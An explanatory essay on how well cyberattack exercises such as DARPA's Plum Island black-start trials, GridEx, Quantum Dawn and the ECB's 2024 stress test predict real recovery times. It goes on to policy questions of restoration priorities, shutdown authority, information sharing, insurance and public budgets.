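Power companies, banks and governments have rehearsed responses to large cyberattacks for about 20 years. The exercises have uncovered many weaknesses in planning and communication. They reveal much less about how long recovery would take, often because the organisers fixed the recovery time in advance.

### Four kinds of exercise

| Kind | What participants do | What it can show about recovery time |
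|---|---|---|
| Discussion, or "tabletop" | Talk through a written scenario | Which decisions people expect to face, but no times |
| Simulation | Do their usual jobs while organisers send them invented reports of damage | How long people take to share news and decide |
| Live technical trial | Repair real equipment while a hired team attacks it | How long repairs take on that equipment, against that team |
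| Supervisory stress test | Answer a regulator's questions and sometimes restore systems as proof | Whether planned times are plausible, and real times for anything they restore |

The US Department of Energy ran a discussion exercise called Liberty Eclipse in Rhode Island in December 2016. In the scenario, refineries across three states stopped and would take seven to 10 days to restart, according to C4ISRNET's *DOE's Liberty Eclipse shows potential effects of cyberattack on U.S. power grid* (2017). The organisers chose that figure, so the exercise could not show how long a restart would really take. On the second morning, the participants moved on to conditions for "Day 15 and beyond", according to the Department of Energy's *Liberty Eclipse Energy Cyber Incident Exercise*. They skipped two weeks in which real staff would have grown tired and some repairs would have failed.

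### Restarting a grid on Plum Island

The best evidence on recovery under attack comes from live trials run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its programme, Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems (RADICS), cost $118 million and held seven exercises before it ended in 2020. The first two took place in laboratories and the rest on Plum Island, a guarded government island off Long Island, New York.

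The teams had to carry out a "black start", which means restarting a dead grid without outside power. Large power stations need electricity to start, so operators begin with a small diesel generator. They extend its power from one substation to the next, along what engineers call a crank path, until they can start a larger generator.

Reporters watched part of the fourth exercise, in November 2018. The organisers had separated some of the island's power lines and ran them at 13,200 volts, with 40 or 50 circuit breakers and substations in trailers. According to Sobczak (2018), in *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test*, the region in the scenario had been without power for a month, so the backup batteries at power stations and substations were flat. Grid operators from real companies ran two fictional utilities, A and B. The energy secretary had ordered Utility B to keep one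 critical building supplied whatever happened. Inflatable figures on the building moved when it had power.

Utility B's crews did not trust their computers, so they first restored power to the building by switching equipment by hand. Both utilities were running by the sixth day. The attackers, another DARPA-funded team, then released a data wiper that forced the defenders to rebuild many of their network settings, according to CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats*. Utility B lost power, and the operators had to bring electricity from Utility A one substation at a time. The building had power again by the end of the seventh day.

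Seven days was also RADICS's target for restoring service after a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Perspecta Labs assists DARPA with simulated cyberattack on Plum Island*. The result does not prove that a grid can meet the target. Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* (2018) explains that the attackers automatically made the exercise harder whenever the defenders were doing too well. They had prepared about 10 days of trouble for a seven-day exercise. The defenders were therefore almost certain to succeed narrowly, near the end, however good they were. Varying the difficulty was a sensible way for DARPA to find out where its tools broke, but it makes the finishing time nearly meaningless.

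Other teams did worse. A participant said on Energy Cast's *Intelligence Island* that his group got some power back after the first day, was hit by another virus, and made "very little progress" for the rest of the week. Michael Toecker, an engineer who helped lead the trials, described the first two days as chaos. In another trial the defenders restored the whole grid, but it collapsed again moments later, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *What Happens When Russian Hackers Come for the Electrical Grid*.

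Setbacks of this kind can lengthen a recovery enormously. Suppose a restart needs five clean days in a row, and on each day the attacker has a 20 per cent chance of knocking everything back to the beginning. The expected time to finish is

(1 ÷ 0.8⁵ − 1) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 10 days.

If the daily risk is 50 per cent, the expected time is 62 days. Inspecting every device before connecting it might lengthen the work from five clean days to seven but cut the daily risk from 20 per cent to 5. The expected time would then drop to just under nine days, so the team would finish sooner despite the extra work. These numbers are invented, and a real setback rarely undoes all the progress, but the Plum Island teams reached the same conclusion by experience. They developed procedures for cleaning each substation of malware before connecting it to the rest.

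### Instruments that lie

The attackers often did more harm with false information than by breaking things. For example, they made a closed circuit breaker appear open. False information can also delay repairs, because an operator who believes a substation has power will not send anyone to restore it. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that in one trial the attackers dimmed a device's screen, and repair crews wasted time diagnosing equipment they thought was dead.

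The remedy was to measure the grid without relying on its own computers. Participants called the result "ground truth". One tool, GridState, came from the research arm of an association of rural electricity companies. T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (2020) describes how it checks a breaker. When the tool detects a command to operate the breaker in the network traffic, it checks whether the line beyond the breaker has voltage. It then alerts an operator, who asks the control room whether anyone there sent the command. If nobody did, a technician drives to the substation and switches the breaker to local control, after which most breakers ignore remote commands.

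The article says GridState gave an accurate picture in every exercise, but the article's author was the association's chief scientist. Walter Weiss, who ran RADICS, was less positive about the tools in general. In 2018 some did not work as planned, and others worked but produced results in a form grid operators could not easily use. Rain grounded a balloon meant to detect live power lines from the air.

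Distrust also wasted time. The researchers spent one of the 2018 trial's seven days pursuing a suspected attack that turned out to be an ordinary irregularity in the grid. An organisation that has just lost its systems to an intruder will probably suspect intruders in every fault, so its staff need to know what the equipment's normal irregularities look like, which they can learn only while the systems are working.

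The operators also needed a way to talk. *Talking After Lights Out* (Janak, Chee and colleagues, 2021) describes an emergency network built for the trials. Crews place a weatherproof box at each substation, and the boxes connect to one another automatically over any available link, such as radio or fibre. Each power company gets a separate network for calls and control signals, and staff connect a device only after inspecting it. Some of the more ambitious parts were never used outside the laboratory. The developers also wrote a chat program for the exercises but eventually replaced it with one the participants already knew, as tends to happen with emergency tools that nobody uses in ordinary times.

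Many delays had nontechnical causes. Utility operators and security specialists did not understand each other's jargon, and one shift operator from New York arrived telling the "cyber nerds" to keep their hands off. In 2018 the researchers often had to repair their own tools, which meant waiting an hour or two for the ferry. Weiss thought a similar delay could last days in a real blackout, because a few experts would be travelling between many sites.

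By the last trial, in October 2020, volunteers from power companies and the National Guard were running the tools themselves, according to DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021). Three fictional companies had to supply one another over five days, and they eventually restored power. Most people took part from home because of the pandemic. CyberScoop's *How the US military used a creepy island to test cyberattacks* (2020) reports that engineers laid fast fibre links to the island for them. A team recovering from a month-long blackout probably could not count on such links.

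The trials still covered only a few dozen breakers, while a real grid has tens of thousands of points, according to DARPA. If operators lose their control software, engineers can spend weeks building a model of the grid by hand before they can restart it safely. Carnegie Mellon University developed a program for RADICS that builds the model in minutes on a laptop. If grid companies install the program beforehand and keep a copy offline, it may shorten a real recovery more than anything the teams did on the island.

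The Department of Energy continued the exercises, and since 2022 it has held full-scale live ones on the island under the old name, Liberty Eclipse. The latest had more than 300 people on site for five days, according to *DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island* (Huffman, 2026). Three teams from power companies defended a working grid with the tools they use at their own companies, against attacks that ranged from clumsy and noisy to skilled and stealthy. The organisers do not score the exercise as a contest. Participants can admit mistakes freely, and the attackers explain afterwards what they did, according to the department's *Practicing Defense and Resilience at Liberty Eclipse*. This format is good for training, but it does not produce a table of recovery times.

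### Electricity and finance

GridEx is much larger than the island trials but involves no real repairs. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, holds it every two years. More than 370 organisations took part in the eighth edition in November 2025, 48 per cent more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). They spent two days responding to a simulated attack by a hostile state, and executives and officials discussed the consequences on the third day. In the scenario, drones attacked a switchyard at a nuclear power station while hackers attacked computers.

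The participants' clearest complaint was about drones. Utility Dive reports that power companies can detect them, but American aviation law mostly prevents the companies from acting until a drone is on the ground. According to ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*, NERC also recommended better communication during large emergencies between the bodies that oversee regional grids and the council through which power company executives work with the government.

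Participants in the 2021 edition had already reported the same problem, according to HSToday. They said communications were "severely strained" and could "essentially halt the grid restoration process". Four years and two exercises later, NERC was still asking for improvements.

In finance, the main American exercise series is Quantum Dawn, run by the trade association SIFMA. About 1,000 people from over 100 financial firms, public agencies and other organisations took part in the eighth exercise, held over three days in November 2025. In the scenario described by SIFMA (2026), a category 5 hurricane flooded data centres in New Jersey, someone cut a transatlantic cable, and ransomware that exploited a zero-day vulnerability struck a fictional clearing house. The clearing house disconnected itself, and the company that settles most American share trades also cut its links to the clearing house.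 A state then claimed responsibility for the cable and the ransomware.

Nearly two-thirds of the participants were highly confident that their organisation could cope with several crises at once. They were comfortable with the hurricane but much less so with the cable and the clearing house, because firms had not fully mapped which suppliers they depended on and had rarely tested the connections together. Only 35 per cent had arranged credentials to get essential staff through police cordons. These credentials matter because many plans assume people will work from home, which is impossible if the telephone network fails.

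SIFMA also found that firms needed more practice at disconnecting a damaged supplier and deciding when to reconnect. It wants suppliers to provide evidence that their systems are clean and firms to follow a common procedure. This could save time, since Change Healthcare's customers did not reconnect until long after some of its services were working. But the exercise did not measure how long it would take to collect the evidence or rebuild the clearing house.

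SIFMA reported that in the 2023 edition, 98 per cent of firms had plans for losing a critical supplier, and 80 per cent said their plans could cover an outage of 24 hours or more. That threshold is low, since a plan that works for only two days would meet it.

The Bank of England's equivalent is SIMEX. The November 2018 exercise lasted one day and simulated a cyberattack on the financial sector. The Bank invited up to 40 firms to volunteer, aiming to improve how firms and authorities coordinate. A day is long enough to discover that two banks are telling the public different things, but too short for any large bank to rebuild its core systems, so SIMEX can't test whether banks could do that in a week.

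The European Central Bank came closer in 2024, when it tested the 109 banks it supervised directly. In its scenario, every preventive measure had failed and an attack had badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. All the banks answered a questionnaire and supplied documents. A sample of 28 also had to run an actual recovery test and prove that it worked. Supervisors then visited those 28 banks.

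The ECB concluded that banks generally had recovery plans, but told them to plan for a wider range of attacks, make sure they could meet their own recovery targets, and get better at assessing their dependence on technology suppliers and estimating their losses. It discussed the results with each bank but did not publish recovery times. The ECB presumably wanted to avoid frightening customers or helping attackers, but it could have published the median for the 28 banks without naming any of them.

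### Exercises across several sectors

CISA's Cyber Storm exercise brings together federal and state agencies, companies and foreign governments. Over 2,000 people took part in March 2022, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII After-Action Report* (2023). The scenario included ransomware, data theft and attacks on industrial equipment. Participants practised their response plans and looked for better ways to coordinate and share information. The next exercise, in 2024, focused on cloud services and the food industry.

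The European Union's Cyber Europe is similar. In June 2024, about 30 national cybersecurity agencies and more than 1,000 experts spent two days responding to simulated attacks by a foreign power on Europe's energy supply. Both series help participants learn whom to call in another country or industry, but they are weak evidence about recovery because nobody has to restore a power station or a food warehouse.

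Exercises have not caught up with the attackers of 2026. GridEx VIII and Quantum Dawn VIII took place five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Quantum Dawn treated AI mostly as a discussion topic. The next GridEx is due in 2027, according to the American Public Power Association. If open-weight models trail the best ones by four to seven months, as estimated, attackers may go through three to six generations of tools between one GridEx and the next.

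Published results from exercises built around AI-run attacks are hard to find. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, a 2026 commentary, proposes using the Cyber Storm exercises to prepare for such attacks. It predicts that an attack of this kind would damage digital communications across several sectors, and recommends that the government set up a physical operations centre where agencies can meet face to face. Organisers could easily test that idea by turning off participants' phones and email on the first morning.

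An AI attacker would also change a live trial. The team on Plum Island had a limited number of people and tricks, and deliberately held some tricks back. Many copies of a model could attack every substation at once, day and night, and try something new after each repair. Defenders would have AI tools too, so the result is hard to predict, which is a good reason to run the trial.

### Whether exercises predict real recovery

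Most exercises are easier than the event they represent. They last from a day to little more than a week, so hardly anyone runs out of fuel or spare parts. The participants know the date and usually arrive rested. Except in the live trials, players generally use ordinary phones and email to respond to the organisers' messages.

The exercises also involve few companies, and those that volunteer probably have more staff and better plans than those that stay away. The United States has about 3,000 electricity companies, so even if all 370 organisations in GridEx had been American power companies, they would have made up only about an eighth of the industry. Live trials have involved even fewer companies, with 15 utilities taking part in RADICS over its whole life.

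Rules can encourage easy tests. American grid companies must test their plans for responding to cyber incidents at least once every 15 months. According to Graham's *GridEx VIII*, taking part in GridEx or using its tabletop materials can help meet this requirement. A company can therefore comply without restoring any computers.

The most trustworthy findings are those that recur. Communications problems appeared in GridEx in 2021 and 2025 and in the live trials on Plum Island, and poorly understood suppliers were a problem in both Quantum Dawn and the ECB's test. Different organisers using different methods are unlikely to have invented the same weaknesses. Recurrence is also discouraging, because it suggests that participants do not fix the problems they find. Part of the explanation may be that each edition of an exercise is harder than the last, so a sector could improve and still fail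 in the same place.

No study seems to have followed organisations from an exercise to a real destructive attack and compared their recovery times with those of similar organisations that had not practised. The nearest evidence comes from surveys. IBM's 2023 report on the cost of data breaches, for example, found that breaches cost about $1.5 million less at organisations that did a lot of incident planning and testing than at those that did little. But organisations that test their plans also tend to have more money and better security, and most data breaches do not involve rebuilding anything.

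The main evidence for practice is therefore how people behave during it. The Plum Island teams were usually confused at first but worked much better by the end of the week. *Does practice make perfect?* (2024), a talk from Idaho National Laboratory on the later Liberty Eclipse exercises, describes gaps between good plans and what people do under pressure. Finding those gaps early almost certainly has some value. How long the benefit lasts is less certain. Brian Lynn, a trainer at the largest American grid operator who advised DARPA, worried that participants' skills would fade once RADICS had ended.

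### A better test

A regulator could learn more by asking an organisation, without warning, to restore one vital service. At a hospital laboratory, for example, an inspector would arrive on a random day within a three-month period and ask staff to rebuild the system that reports blood tests, using blank computers and known-good copies, with every outside connection unplugged. The normal system would keep running in the next room so that no patient waits longer for a result. Staff would not be allowed to telephone a supplier or look up a password on the working network.

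The inspector records how long the staff take to find the copies, log in, process the first 100 samples and reach the laboratory's normal daily volume. The inspector could also check the rebuilt system's accuracy by comparing its results with those of the normal system. With the director's permission, the inspector might alter a few records in one of the backup copies beforehand to see whether anyone notices.

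Choosing the laboratories at random would avoid the bias towards volunteers, and the sample could be fairly small. If 10 per cent of all laboratories would fail, the chance that 30 chosen at random would all pass is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4 per cent.

Thirty passes would be good evidence that fewer than a tenth of laboratories would fail. The regulator could publish the range of times and the most common causes of delay without naming any laboratory.

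According to the Idaho talk, few grid operators would allow simulated attacks on their live systems, and the same objection applies to hospitals and banks. Using spare machines avoids most of this problem, though the machines cost money and staff lose a day or more of work. For a power grid, inspectors could use a separate set of substations like the one on Plum Island.

Even this test would be easier than a mass attack. The staff would have electricity, and nobody would be breaking in again while they worked. Banning outside help would simulate the shortage of responders, but a one-day test can't show how staff would cope in their sixth week of working by hand. Repeating the test a year later with a different shift would at least show whether the laboratory could rebuild the system without the two people who were on duty the first time.

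## Who coordinates, who can order a shutdown and who pays

Few organisations will rehearse a full rebuild of their systems unless a government requires it or shares the cost, because much of the benefit goes to others. In a mass attack, the government would also have to decide which services to restore first and whether to shut down systems that still work.

### Why companies prepare too little

A company that stops working pays for its own repairs and lost sales but rarely for its customers' losses. In the NotPetya attack, customers of the companies hit lost an estimated four times as much as the companies themselves. Suppose a backup system costs $1 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a long stoppage by one percentage point. A stoppage would cost the company $50 million and its customers $200 million. The company won't buy the system because it would save the company only $500,000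 a year on average, even though it would save the company and its customers a combined $2.5 million.

Customers could pay a supplier to prepare better, but they can't easily check whether it has done so, and each would rather the others paid. The volunteers who maintain open-source code have even less reason to spend money on preparing than suppliers do, since they lose no sales when their code fails.

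Courts could make companies take more of the damage into account. The company that attackers broke into is usually the one held liable under American law, according to CSIS's *Who Pays?* Equifax, a credit-reporting firm, paid $575 million to $700 million in settlements after a data breach, but SolarWinds escaped liability for the 2020 attack that spread through its software. CSIS wants the government to decide whether makers of insecure software should be liable, as carmakers are for unsafe cars. A rule that made them liable would have to exempt volunteers, who might otherwise stop publishing their code. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, largely exempts code that nobody sells.

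Public help can make companies prepare even less. Suppose a company has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing £500 million, and could halve that chance by spending £3 million a year. The spending is worthwhile because it prevents an average of £5 million in losses a year. But if the company expects the government to cover 60 per cent of any loss, its own saving falls to £2 million and it is better off not spending the money. Jaguar Land Rover reportedly had no cyber insurance when attackers struck in 2025, and the government still guaranteed its bank loan. Competitors that pay for insurance might now see less reason to do so.

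A government can reduce this problem by announcing its terms beforehand. For example, it might lend only to companies that had kept tested offline backups, and at a higher interest rate than banks normally charge. But nobody would believe a threat to let a city's only water company fail, so rules and inspections work better for companies like that.

### What to restore first

*National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Estonian officials, bankers, academics and software executives, sorts services by how long a country can manage without them. The top group, called the "Minimum Viable State", can be down only for minutes. It includes emergency telephone lines, the population register, the controls for power and water, and settlement at the central bank. Taxes, ports and most of what large banks do can run in reduced form for hours or days,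 and everything else can wait. The paper recommends a law limiting the top group to a realistic size, which seems wise because ministries will tend to think their own services belong in it.

Services in the same group still have to take turns. Suppose one team must restore a payment system, which takes 10 days and does £30 million of harm for each day it is down, and a port, which takes 3 days and does £12 million. Starting with the payment system leads to total harm of

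(10 × 30) + (13 × 12) = £456 million.

Starting with the port leads to

(3 × 12) + (13 × 30) = £426 million.

The team should start with the service that has the highest ratio of daily harm to days of repair work, so the port, at 4, comes before the payment system, at 3. The rule assumes that neither service depends on the other and that daily harm stays constant. A hospital's losses may grow as its staff tire, so it might move up the list.

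### When to switch off a system that still works

Sometimes a system seems to work but its operator suspects an intruder. Take a fuel distributor's ordering system, with invented figures. Inspecting it takes five days whether it is on or off. Switching it off for those five days costs £10 million for certain. If an intruder is present and strikes while it is running, the extra harm is £200 million. The average cost of leaving it on is therefore

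chance of an intruder × chance the intruder strikes within five days × £200 million.

On an ordinary day the chance of an intruder might be 1 per cent. Leaving the system on then costs at most £2 million, so the distributor should keep it running. Now suppose an alarm sounds, and that this alarm goes off in 80 per cent of real intrusions but also on 5 per cent of healthy systems. The chance of an intruder rises to

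(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 14 per cent.

If an intruder were certain to strike within five days, leaving the system on would cost £28 million on average, and the distributor should switch it off. If the chance of a strike in that time is below about 36 per cent, the distributor should inspect the system while it runs. A ransomware gang will probably strike soon after it gets in, but a state's hackers may be saving their access for a war.

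About six in seven systems shut down on this evidence would turn out to be healthy. A manager who follows the rule will usually appear to have made a mistake, which is a good reason to agree on the rule beforehand.

A tested fallback makes the decision easier. If taking orders by telephone cut the cost of a shutdown to £2 million, switching off would make sense whenever the chance of a strike exceeded about 7 per cent. The New York Stock Exchange had no tested fallback when Superstorm Sandy approached in October 2012, and it closed for two days. *After the Attack* (Harvey and Montgomery, 2023) reports that the only alternative to closing was an electronic-only trading system that nobody had tested.

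The best choice for the company may also be wrong for the public. If the distributor would bear only £40 million of the £200 million in harm, its expected loss from leaving the system on is at most £5.6 million, so it will keep the system running. A water company may instead shut down too readily, because it would lose only a few days' revenue while its customers would lose their water. These conflicts are the main argument for letting a public authority make some of these decisions.

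### Who may give the order

American law gives the power to order a shutdown to different officials for different systems. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to disconnect equipment. On 31 January 2024 it gave them about two days to disconnect certain Ivanti remote-access products that attackers were exploiting. The energy secretary can give electricity companies emergency orders, for 15 days at a time, once the president has declared a grid security emergency. No official has a general power to make a hospital or software company disconnect.

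Raieste and colleagues propose that a regulator should be able to "ground" a vital digital system, as an aviation regulator grounds an unsafe aircraft, or force its operator to switch to a tested fallback. The law would grant the power in advance, limit how long an order lasts and let a court review it quickly. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, includes a power for ministers to direct regulated companies when national security is at risk.

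In 2017, Estonia suspended the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards after researchers found a flaw in the cards' chip. People use these cards to sign contracts and log in to public services, but the country kept working because it had other ways to confirm people's identities.

An intruder who knows what evidence triggers a shutdown order could fake that evidence and trick the regulator into ordering a harmful shutdown. Requiring two independent signs of compromise would make this harder, but it would also delay justified shutdowns. Governments also need to decide who pays for a mistaken order. If companies bear the whole cost, they may hide their suspicions from the regulator.

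### Official messages and legal protection

A shutdown order works only if it reaches the people who must carry it out. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) recommends the American military's practice of giving each vital communications link a primary method and three backups. An energy ministry might use email, then mobile phones, then satellite phones, then shortwave radio. The backups help only if the methods don't share a network. The American government's priority telephone service, for example, moves officials' calls to the front of the queue on congested public networks, but it can't connect a call if those networks are down.

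Staff must also be able to tell whether a message is genuine, because AI can imitate a minister's voice. Printed codes kept in a safe would let an operator check a shutdown order over any link. Raieste and colleagues advise each ministry to prepare its public messages and advertise one official channel to the public before a crisis. They cite Taiwan, whose ministries try to answer a false rumour within about an hour.

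Companies will share warnings only if they don't expect to be punished for it. In the United States their main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the act shields companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about threats and defences, and keeps regulators from using that information against them.

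Congress let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 and again for several days after January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). The latest extension lasts until 11 December 2026. Banks and power companies want the law extended until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). But Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, insists on adding a provision about free speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). A company's lawyers can't easily approve a long-term agreement to share threat information when the legal protection for sharing may end within days.

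Those who act in an emergency also need legal protection. A bank that disconnects a payment company on good evidence may face claims for breach of contract if it turns out to be wrong. A law could protect such decisions for a few days if the bank recorded its reasons at the time.

### The plan Congress asked for

The U.S. Code's *Continuity of the economy plan*, which became law on 1 January 2021, required the president to write a plan to "maintain and restore the economy" after a severe cyberattack or other disaster. The plan had to identify which power, payment, communications, fuel and transport systems to put first, and which industries would need protected copies of their data. It also had to consider stand-alone analog controls for vital machinery, reserves of scarce goods and government credit for key companies. The first version was due within two years, with updates at least every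 three years after that.

According to Harvey and Montgomery, the White House waited a year before giving CISA the job, with very little money to do it. A brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, warned that CISA could write a plan but only the president could make other departments carry it out (FDD 2022).

In August 2023, Congress received a 29-page document on the issue. The Record's *Lawmaker slams White House refusal to create plan for economy* says the document described a new plan as unnecessary because several existing plans already covered recovery. Harvey and Montgomery called it "a report and not a plan" and noted that it contradicted itself by also acknowledging that existing plans might have gaps. The main federal disaster plan, for example, does not focus on economic recovery. Many of the plans were about a decade old, and the report made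 nobody responsible for updating them.

The administration reasonably argued that another plan might confuse people in a crisis, and Harvey and Montgomery agreed that the government probably had most of the emergency powers it needed. Montgomery was not a neutral judge, because he had directed the commission that first proposed the plan. But the document did not specify which services should be restored first, which was much of what Congress had asked for. Harvey and Montgomery wanted the president's homeland security adviser to lead the work alongside a senior executive from industry, with a full-time manager to run exercises and keep the plans current.

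The next update was due by 2026, but there appears to be no public plan yet. GAO reports that the government paused its newer critical infrastructure policy in 2025 for a review and did not expect to finish its guidance until June 2026.

### Coordination without command

In a major cyberattack, federal agencies would meet in the Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* describes as an informal forum. CISA is the national coordinator, but it lacks clear authority to direct other agencies, and private companies mostly don't have to cooperate. CSIS recommends giving a lead organisation, such as CISA, more authority and creating a physical operations centre for officials from CISA, the Energy Department, the FBI, the military, intelligence agencies, and state and local governments.

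A shared room would let people coordinate when telephones fail, but someone would still have to decide whether a scarce team of responders goes to a power company or an air base. That person must be able to overrule a cabinet department, which is why Harvey and Montgomery prefer a White House official to CISA. The White House has too few staff to run the daily work, so it would still depend on CISA.

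CISA has lost nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of its workforce, since President Trump returned to office (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). In September some 250 prospective hires were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). But the president's 2027 budget would cut another $700 million and could lead to 900 more layoffs (Clark and Mannix, 2026, *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*). If Congress agreed, CISA would have about half the staff it had when Trump returned, even after the new hiring.

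### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The main new American institution is Gold Eagle, which President Trump ordered in June 2026 and the government launched in July. It collects reports of flaws that AI has found, removes duplicates, checks which are real, and passes the most urgent to software makers and operators. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, run it together. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle would use "existing authorities and resources", which suggests it will get little new money. Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

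Experts interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) had many doubts about the clearinghouse. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said the Carnegie Mellon University team whose system handles the reports has too few analysts. She expected most researchers to keep reporting directly to software makers. A central list of unrepaired flaws would also attract spies and criminals. Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor thought the private sector was already doing the job well, and that the government should restaff CISA instead of creating something new.

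Gold Eagle's work checking whether reported flaws are real may matter less than its designers expected. Nearly all the flaws that outside firms have reviewed for Anthropic were real, so the larger problem is finding people to fix them. The experts were more hopeful about using Gold Eagle to tell operators which patches matter most, because the government knows things a small water company doesn't about which industries foreign hackers are targeting. Moussouris wanted the Treasury to record a baseline immediately, because otherwise nobody will know whether the clearinghouse helped. A good measure would be how many days pass between Gold Eagle receiving a report of a flaw and a sample of water and power companies installing the patch.

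Gold Eagle doesn't replace the CVE catalogue, which also depends on federal money. Security leaders at a 2026 conference called the catalogue "weirdly fragile", according to American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026).

### How other countries organise it

The Nordic countries plan for a cyberattack as part of "total defence", in which soldiers, companies and citizens have roles in a war or disaster. In 2024 Sweden revived compulsory civilian service, starting with emergency services and electricity supply. Finland groups its critical companies by industry to plan together, and pays for emergency stocks through a small levy on energy. These arrangements do more to address the shortage of people who can run systems by hand than a new security agency would. They depend on decades of conscription and trust in government, so a country starting now probably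 couldn't copy them within a year or two.

Estonia also keeps copies of its most important registers in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement that gives the servers protection much like an embassy's. If attackers destroyed the computers at home, Estonia would still have a record of who owns each house. A copy can also preserve false entries, so Raieste and colleagues recommend that each entry carry an official's digital signature and the hash of the entry before it. If an intruder alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, which shows where the tampering began. The method can't catch a false entry signed with a stolen key.

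Japan has responded to the attacks of 2026 with new funding, while South Korea has proposed duties and fines for companies. A 2025 Japanese law also lets the police and military disable servers that attackers are using, normally with an independent commission's approval. In January 2026 Britain's government announced a £210 million plan to improve its own departments' security. The EU relies more on regulation, and since September 2026 its Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it.

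The EU has also set up a reserve of private incident responders that member countries can call on, funded with €36 million over three years. If a responder costs €10,000 a week, the reserve can pay for 1,200 responder-weeks a year. That would rebuild the systems of 30 victims at 40 responder-weeks each, which is useful in an ordinary year but not when thousands need help.

### What insurers will not cover

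Insurance works well when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing £10 million. It can expect to pay about £100 million a year, and will very rarely pay more than £200 million. If the risk is instead a 1 per cent chance a year of one attack hitting all 1,000 companies, the average payment is the same, but in the year of the attack the insurer owes £10 billion and goes bankrupt.

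Insurers exclude many of the losses that a mass attack would cause. Policies often leave out failures of the power grid or the internet. After the NotPetya attack, Merck's insurers refused to pay its $1.4 billion claim, arguing that the attack was an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023, finding that the exclusion was meant for traditional warfare, and they later settled. Since March 2023, Lloyd's has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Payment may then depend on proving who carried out the attack, which can take months, but victims need money in the first weeks.

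Some insurers and brokers want governments to cover the largest losses, as the United States already does for terrorism. Under that scheme, once losses are large enough, the government pays 80 per cent of what exceeds each insurer's own share. If cyber losses were $60 billion and insurers' own shares came to $10 billion, the government would pay $40 billion and the insurers $20 billion. This would let insurers offer cover they now refuse, but like any other rescue, it would tempt companies to prepare less. A government could limit cover to companies that had shown they could restore a vital system. Insurance mainly keeps companies solvent while they wait for responders, and doesn't shorten the queue.

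### Budgets and the scale of need

The table compares some public budgets with rough measures of need. The comparisons give only a sense of scale, because none of the budgets is meant to cover the whole need.

| Budget | Amount | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, cyber defence allocation | ¥10 billion ($63 million) | About ¥80 per resident |
| EU reserve of responders | €36 million over three years | About 30 rebuilds a year |
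| Britain, security of government departments | £210 million | A ninth of the first estimate of the Jaguar Land Rover attack's cost |
| US grants to state and local governments, 2022 to 2025 | $1 billion | $20,000 for each of about 50,000 community water systems, if they had received all of it |
| Gold Eagle | No public figure | Thousands of flaws already await patches |

Patches for open-source software may be the cheapest item. In November, Anthropic had reported 4,458 flaws for which it knew of no fix. If a skilled engineer needed two days at $1,000 a day to write and test each patch, fixing them all would cost about $9 million. If 94 per cent of the 28,000 candidates still waiting were real flaws, patching those would add about $53 million. Both sums are far smaller than the possible losses. Even with the money, though, it would take time to train engineers who know each program.

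Small utilities need far more. Separating a waterworks' controls from its office network might cost $100,000. At that price, doing so at every American community water system would cost $5 billion, not including spare parts or training staff to work by hand. The $100,000 is a guess, and many small systems have few computers to separate, so the true total could be several times lower or higher.

No government appears to have published a reliable estimate of what it would cost to prepare a whole economy to run without trusted networks. The costs of attacks are uncertain too, and CSIS thinks companies' reported losses are probably too low. Most operators don't yet know which connections they depend on, so they can't say what it would cost to replace them. A government could learn a lot by paying engineers to prepare 100 randomly chosen waterworks for three months of isolation, then publishing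 the bills.
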